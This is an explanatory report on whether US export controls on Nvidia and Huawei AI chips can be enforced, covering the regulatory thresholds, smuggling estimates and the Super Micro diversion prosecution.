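# Can export controls on Nvidia and Huawei AI chips be enforced worldwide?

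## What do the chip export rules cover?

An AI chip is a processor that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training and running a large AI model consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and doing these steps in parallel makes an AI chip far faster at this work than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games. Developers of large models link thousands of these chips together in data centres. Nvidia is the leading supplier, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a competing line called Ascend.

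Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence from BIS generally depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

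The stated reasons for the rules are military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China was mobilising vast resources to modernise its armed forces, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS listed more dangers, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Because of an executive order on terminology, the 2026 rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", but the goods covered are the same.

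### How a chip falls under 3A090

BIS lists controlled goods in numbered entries, and entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. The entry defines them by performance rather than brand, so it can include GPUs, programmable logic chips and processors designed for a single application. The thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The November 2026 rule changed the places for which the entry requires a licence, but BIS's summary of that rule lists no change to the thresholds.

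| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

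The formula includes the 2 because industry datasheets count one multiply-and-add step as two operations. Bit length matters because most chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's modes give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's computing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. This second measure covers small, efficient chips. Without it, a buyer could match the computing power of restricted chips by using more chips that each stayed under the TPP limit.

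Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that is no longer the company's fastest, meets both tests in 3A090.a, either of which would be enough for the rule to cover it. Nvidia's datasheet lists about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. 3A090 counts performance without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 989.5. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4800. Dividing that by the chip's 814 square millimetres of silicon gives a performance density of about 19.4, against a limit of 5.92.

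Designers can also build chips that fall just below fixed thresholds. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a peak of 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below 3.2, so 3A090 doesn't cover it. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the Trump administration placed new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips in April 2025, and the H20 was the main Nvidia product affected. The earlier, 2022 version of 3A090 had applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with simpler paragraphs based on performance.

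The entry excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4800, which exempts most gaming cards. Those at or above 4800 are still covered, but may qualify for a licence exception (a standing permission that replaces an individual licence).

A chip remains controlled when it is put into a server. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, and in 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries so that equipment listed elsewhere for another reason, such as encryption, would also be covered. Paragraph 3A090.c, added in December 2024, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the package that included this addition.

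These calculations rely on the manufacturer's figures, since BIS assumes the highest speed claimed in the chip's manual or brochure. That is reasonable for Nvidia, which has a commercial reason to advertise performance. It is less safe when an unfamiliar designer has a reason to understate the performance of a chip it orders from a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have therefore had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption with a statement from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or in some cases by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

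### Why American law applies abroad

A controlled chip remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. Shipping a server containing one from California to Singapore is an export, sending it on to Malaysia is a reexport, and passing it to another company within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own licence, even when no American takes part. US agencies say that "the law follows the goods", a phrase that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes to explain why foreign resellers are liable too. In January 2026, for example, BIS settled a case with a European company whose subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a Chinese factory without a licence.

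Most advanced chips, however, are made outside the United States. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Nvidia's. The foreign direct product rule brings such goods under American law. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore be covered because of the machines used to make it, even if it contains no American parts.

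The foreign direct product rule has several versions. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* lists which technology and products each version covers, and which destinations or users trigger it. The version for advanced computing applies to all destinations, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A chip that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. That depends on the destination, the user and the use.

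A June 2026 case shows how far the rule extends. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch made sensors and automotive software in Germany. Their plants relied on equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of American technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. According to Miller & Chevalier, these facts together meant that the German goods needed American licences. BIS found that Bosch's small compliance team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020. Small resellers are unlikely to be better equipped than a company of Bosch's size.

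A different rule covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal, or *de minimis*, share of controlled American content. Companies have misread this rule too. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea and treated the resulting equipment as foreign-made. BIS disagreed, because the company's staff had applied a country-of-origin test that is used for imports but is not in the EAR.

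BIS concluded in 2009 that offering computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips abroad that it could not have bought for its own data centre. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence for chips that the supplier knows will serve such customers on a large scale.

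### Who needs a licence to receive a chip

BIS places countries in groups, and the most important one for the chip rules is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rules name Macau separately. Membership follows the State Department's list of embargoed countries, so it can change for reasons unrelated to chips. For example, BIS removed Cambodia in February 2026 after the State Department had done so.

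The controls on D:5 countries also apply to their companies abroad. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent company there, has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore faces much the same restrictions as its parent.

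Chips also need a licence to go to countries in D:5 and in two wider groups, D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile proliferation concerns). On 19 November 2026 BIS extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have an unacceptable risk of diversion. Diversion means the movement of chips to a place, user or use that the rules do not allow. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this extension if the supplier files certain reports. Chips can still go to large parts of the world without a licence. For example, a German company with no Chinese parent can generally receive an H100 in Germany. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but BIS never enforced it.

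The Entity List names foreign organisations that no one may supply with controlled items without a licence from BIS. Huawei has been on it since 2019. BIS has traditionally applied the list only to the organisations it names, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule less than two months later during trade negotiations with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the parent-company test already closes much of this gap in law, but the seller still has to find out who the parent is.

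### What a seller has to know

A company that ships a controlled chip directly to China without the necessary licence breaks the rules even if it didn't understand them. Many cases involving companies further from the final user depend on whether the company knew, or had reason to know, that a violation had occurred or would occur (the knowledge standard). Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

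In practice, the standard works through red flags, which are warning signs in a transaction, such as a buyer with no apparent use for the goods. A red flag obliges the seller to ask further questions. Avellar and Grunewald point out that exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding information they could have had. In 2025, BIS alleged that the chip-design software company Cadence had reason to know that one of its Chinese customers was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. It also alleged that Cadence knew of circumstances that should have led it to look further.

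The standard has limits, though. A seller who asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers may have no knowledge at all.

### Two different enforcement problems

Nvidia's chips are legal products, but sending them to a prohibited place or user violates the rules. An H100 in a warehouse in Taiwan may be headed to a permitted customer or to a smuggler, and inspecting the chip won't show which. To prove a violation, investigators have to reconstruct the chip's route and establish what each seller knew.

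BIS believes Huawei's most advanced Ascend chips were probably made with specified American technology and without a licence, which would make them unlawful from manufacture. Huawei is on the Entity List, so a version of the foreign direct product rule covers chips that anyone makes for it with such technology, even inside China. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that, in Morrison Foerster's reading, creates a presumption that dealings in certain China-linked AI chips would violate American controls. The presumption doesn't prove a violation for any particular chip, but if it holds, there is no need to trace the chip's route. A data centre in any country that buys or uses one then risks breaching General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in an item while knowing that a violation is connected with it. Enforcement is difficult for BIS because Huawei, its factories and most of its customers are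 in China, where American officials have little power to investigate or punish.

### How Nvidia's chips reach data centres

Enforcing the rules on Nvidia's chips means following the sales chain, which Avellar and Grunewald describe. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which install the chips, often eight to a machine. Still others buy from the many resellers around the world, which are mostly smaller firms. The resellers get their stock from a few large distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, which seldom deal with the final customer. The chips end up in data centres, some of which belong to companies that rent the chips to other users.

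Nvidia can watch a handful of distributors fairly closely, but it sees much less of a reseller's customers. Under current law, neither Nvidia nor a server builder is responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Every reseller in the chain is liable in its own right, but the information needed to apply the law becomes scarcer with each sale. The reseller's records are abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical for BIS to track chips through a foreign company without formal cooperation from that company's government. They also consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip.

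The rules have also changed often, which adds to the work of every company in the chain. The table lists the main changes since October 2022.

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS introduces licence requirements for advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, going to China | BIS |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites 3A090 around TPP and performance density | BIS |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement begins for companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they are | Greenberg Traurig |
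| December 2024 | BIS adds two foreign direct product rules and 140 Entity List names, and expands its chip controls | Squire Patton Boggs |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and, a day later, new checks for foundries and packaging companies | Miller & Chevalier |
| May 2025 | BIS drops enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule and warns about Huawei's Ascend chips | Miller & Chevalier |
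| September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, then suspends it in November | Miller & Chevalier |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of licences for some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200 | Morrison Foerster |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS adds five countries, restricts large-scale remote access and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

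## How many restricted Nvidia chips reach China?

Nobody has published a count of the restricted chips that reach China, so researchers infer the number from sources such as court filings, dealers' listings and customs records. In an influential early study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity China acquired that year for training AI models (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the capacity for running them (range 1 to 30 percent).

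CNAS based these figures on sales by dealers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise them and journalists can count the dealers. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. CNAS multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for how many chips each one sold in a year. The range for sales ran from about 200 chips to 12,000, which explains much of the spread in the result.

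### The 2026 estimate

The research group Epoch AI tracks the world's AI computing power, and its *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that chips worth 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and the H20 as about 0.15. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would supply most of China's AI computing power.

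Epoch AI blended two estimates. The first starts from alleged cases of diversion in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts this total for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer, adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer, and gives a median of 700,000. The blend gives more weight to the first estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

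The table uses Epoch AI's comparison with earlier work, which lists the CNAS median as 136,000 chips. The other earlier estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Brackets show 90 percent ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
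| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to the B200 and similar chips. Estimates therefore need to specify whether they count chips or computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for the two years, which is consistent with either Epoch AI's chip count or ChinaTalk's total in H100-equivalents.

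The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its 2025 projection on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. If those assumptions are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Customs records, missing servers and tenders

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on counting dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a gap would be expected if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian officials and importers had less reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials. But the gap does not prove smuggling,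 because trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country, and not every server contains restricted chips. The method also covers only one route.

Another approach compares what a company bought with what its data centres hold. In late 2025 Nvidia checked the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A similar check compares the power that chips would need with the data centre capacity available. Grunewald notes that the servers one Bangkok company reportedly received would need over 100 megawatts of capacity, and Thailand has only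 a few hundred. Such a gap suggests that the chips are not where the buyer said, but it doesn't show where they went.

Chinese tenders and procurement records name the final buyer, which the other methods rarely do. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported further purchases. These numbers are much smaller than the other estimates because researchers can count only the chips mentioned in public documents, and private companies don't have to publish tenders. Although the records are good evidence that smuggling happens, they are a poor basis for estimating its scale.

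Interviews have produced larger numbers. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that journalists at The Information spoke to members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. A year later the Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions on the H20. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

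### What the dollar figures mean in chips

Many of these reports give only a sum of money, which has to be divided by a price per chip to estimate the number of chips. In the largest prosecution so far, the case involving the server builder Super Micro, Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips. That is $31,250 per chip, including its share of the server. At this price, the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade data corresponds to about 100,000 chips, or 50,000 a year.

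The estimate depends on whether the sums are manufacturers' prices or resale prices in China. Smuggled servers can resell there for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged, so a sum paid by Chinese buyers represents fewer chips than the same sum paid to the manufacturer. If the Malaysian figures reflect resale prices at the high end of that range, the gap shrinks to about 50,000 chips over the two years.

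These amounts are small for Nvidia. The company reports revenue rather than chip counts, so it is easier to compare them in dollars. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) cites a company filing in which $23.7 billion was 18 percent of a year's revenue. Revenue for that year, which ended in January 2025, was therefore about $130 billion, and $1.6 billion a year of smuggled servers is little more than 1 percent of that.

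A comparison that covers every smuggling route has to use computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's stock, that stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and smugglers took just under 4 percent of them.

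The same chips matter much more to China. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China lawfully received roughly one million Nvidia chips in 2024, and Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. The 50,000 chips a year from the Malaysian calculation would equal 5 percent of the lawful Nvidia chips and a quarter of Huawei's output. But most of the lawful chips were models Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, such as the H20. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 330,000 H20s.

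The lawful supply of AI chips to China in 2026 is also hard to estimate. American officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee disclosure reported in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), but approved chips may not have been delivered. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s had entered mainland China by November, eleven months after Washington allowed those sales.

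### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Smuggling cases that reach a court or a newspaper are a biased sample. A scheme that runs for months through several companies leaves more evidence than a few servers in a container, and the most skilful smugglers leave the least. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the volume, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The two ends of that range imply totals that differ by a factor of eight. Its estimate of a quarter is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

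Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged computing power, and the figures for both are open to dispute. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, but they specify shipments worth only $510 million. If Nvidia is right that it has found Megaspeed's chips, the total from known cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for both possibilities, which is one reason its range is wide.

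Double counting, by contrast, can make the total too high. The same chip may appear in both an indictment and a news report on the Chinese market. The Financial Times described sales from April to July 2025, when the alleged Super Micro scheme was active, and Super Micro's servers were among the most popular on the black market. Adding the newspaper's $1 billion to the $2.5 billion from the alleged scheme could therefore count many of the same machines twice. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging its two estimates rather than adding them.

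Some reports also mix smuggled chips with rented ones. In November 2026 The Information described a network linked to a former Megaspeed executive that had supplied Chinese companies with about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald says it is unclear how many of these were also among Megaspeed's purchases. The network sold either chips or access to them, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the account did not establish how much hardware physically reached China. Epoch AI excludes rented chips from its estimate because renting a chip abroad is not smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's estimate of a third.

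### Jensen Huang's two statements

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports that the company's best chips were reaching China. Caro quotes him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Huang also pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes, but this is a weak argument, since freight companies move heavy servers every day. According to American prosecutors, the Super Micro defendants got $510 million of servers into China in April and May 2025.

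On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He also testified that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, so it is unclear whether he knew when he made the earlier statement.

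Jensen Huang's testimony ended the public disagreement between Nvidia and its critics over whether chips are smuggled, but it did not improve estimates of how many. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), the China specialist Chris McGuire writes that the most important purpose of the hearings was to find out how many chips had been diverted, and that Huang "could not, or would not" provide the number.

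### How much smuggling could the controls absorb?

There is no share of diversion at which the controls suddenly stop working. Each smuggled chip narrows the American lead a little, and the early ones narrow it most because China starts from so little. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. If *s* is the amount smuggled, as a fraction of what the United States obtains, the lead becomes:

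lead = 31 ÷ (1 + 31*s*)

Smuggling equal to 5 percent of the American supply, which is close to what Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, would reduce the American lead from 31 times to about 12. At 10 percent, the lead would be just under 8. IFP estimated that licensed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's current chips, would cut it to less than 4. By this formula, smugglers would have to move more than a fifth of the American supply to reduce the lead as much. At the volumes researchers now estimate, the controls still leave China with far less than it could buy on an open market, but smuggling removes more than half of the lead that a perfectly enforced ban would give.

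Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares computing power already installed or available, and reaches smaller ratios. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. It does not separate the effects of the three measures, so the part due to enforcement against smuggling alone is unknown.

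Supporters of tighter controls, including McGuire and the AI company Anthropic, think even a temporary lead is worth protecting. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic argues that AI systems may soon build their own successors, and that the country with more computing power then could gain a decisive advantage. Huang and others reply that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and lose a chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

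Huawei's output does little to support Huang's argument in the short run. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of Nvidia's output to China, they would supply more computing power than Huawei is expected to produce. The longer run is less certain. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium Group projects a 17-fold American lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only a fivefold lead if it grows fast. It considers action against smuggling necessary even under a policy that would let Chinese companies rent American chips openly.

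## How do the chips get there, and why do checks miss them?

American court records contain the most detailed public accounts of how restricted chips reach China. Three sets of prosecutions since late 2025 cover most of the places where someone could have stopped a shipment, from the server builder's sales office to the foreign buyer's warehouse. Many of the details are allegations not yet proven in court.

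### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging three people with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the Californian server builder Supermicro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors have not charged the company. Supermicro (2026) announced the same day that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

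The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the customer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, this intermediary ("Company-1" in the indictment) bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At the chip price implied by Epoch AI's estimate, an eight-chip server costs about $250,000, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 10,000.

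### One server, from order to arrival

Prosecutors say that a buyer in China would reach Liaw and Chang through a broker, and that Liaw and Chang then told executives at Company-1, a Southeast Asian company, to order the server in Company-1's name. A sale to the real buyer would have needed a licence, and neither Super Micro nor the defendants had one. But until November 2026, a company without a Chinese parent could buy advanced chips in Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so BIS did not review such orders in advance.

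The first check was therefore Super Micro's own. Its staff had to approve a sale before the company allocated the servers, and they wanted to know who would use the machines. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave them false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. The reviewers relied on the buyer's documents and the word of senior colleagues, but the buyer and those colleagues were allegedly part of the scheme.

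Company-1's growing orders prompted Super Micro's compliance team, which is responsible for keeping the company within export law, to put shipments on hold and begin audits. The indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), alleges that Liaw, a founder of the company, and Chang then took steps to have the holds lifted. It also alleges that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

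The leases were also weak evidence. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 such servers would need around 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Few sites in Southeast Asia can supply that much. The compliance team could have tested the claim by asking the landlord or the electricity company, neither of which had an obvious reason to lie.

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company there allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. This last leg ran between foreign countries, so American customs officers had no part in it. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025, or about 2,000 machines at $250,000 each.

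Super Micro's auditors visited Company-1's storage sites in August 2025, about three months after those shipments. Before the visit, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. Chang is also accused of helping to control the auditors' access and arranging for a "friendly" auditor. The audit could have revealed that servers were missing, but it came too late to keep them out of China.

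In December 2025 the Commerce Department made its own end-use check, a visit to confirm that the exported goods were where the buyer said. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for this visit by loosening labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it may not have fooled the officials. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the investigation had lasted more than a year, so agents may already have suspected Company-1 at the time of the visit.

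Anyone who counted the boxes and read the stickers would have found what the paperwork promised. But a replica cannot start up or run a calculation, so switching on a few machines would have exposed the deception. If only the $510 million of servers had gone, about a fifth of the 10,000 would have been replicas. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* machines is then:

chance = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

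For 20 machines this is about 99 percent. This figure holds only if the auditor chooses the machines, since Company-1 could pick only real ones. The storage site was also a warning sign. AI servers lose value quickly as new models appear, so a cloud company has little reason to leave thousands of them in a warehouse for months.

### The December 2026 indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, adding a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) also names Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

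Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers and coordinated their shipment to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes Blanche as saying Shao used his companies "as a front" to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

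These allegations point to a weakness in checks that rely on a customer's name. In The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), Super Micro says it began blocking Megaspeed in February 2025 and blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. But blocking a customer does little if the customer can order through another company. To find the connection, a seller would need to know who owned the new buyer and where its money came from.

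Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The court moved his trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang and Shao are fugitives.

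Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty in October. Patel lists four counts, including obstruction of justice. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed broadly as prosecutors describe it, but they still have to prove what Liaw knew and did.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The buyers in Operation Gatekeeper were inside the United States, so their purchases were not exports. When the Justice Department announced the investigation in December 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

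That figure includes chips that Hsu never received. Hao Global agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, according to court documents reported by the Houston news site Click2Houston (2025). But the company paid only $53 million, about a third of the price, according to the local news site Covering Katy. So probably far fewer than 7,032 chips left the country.

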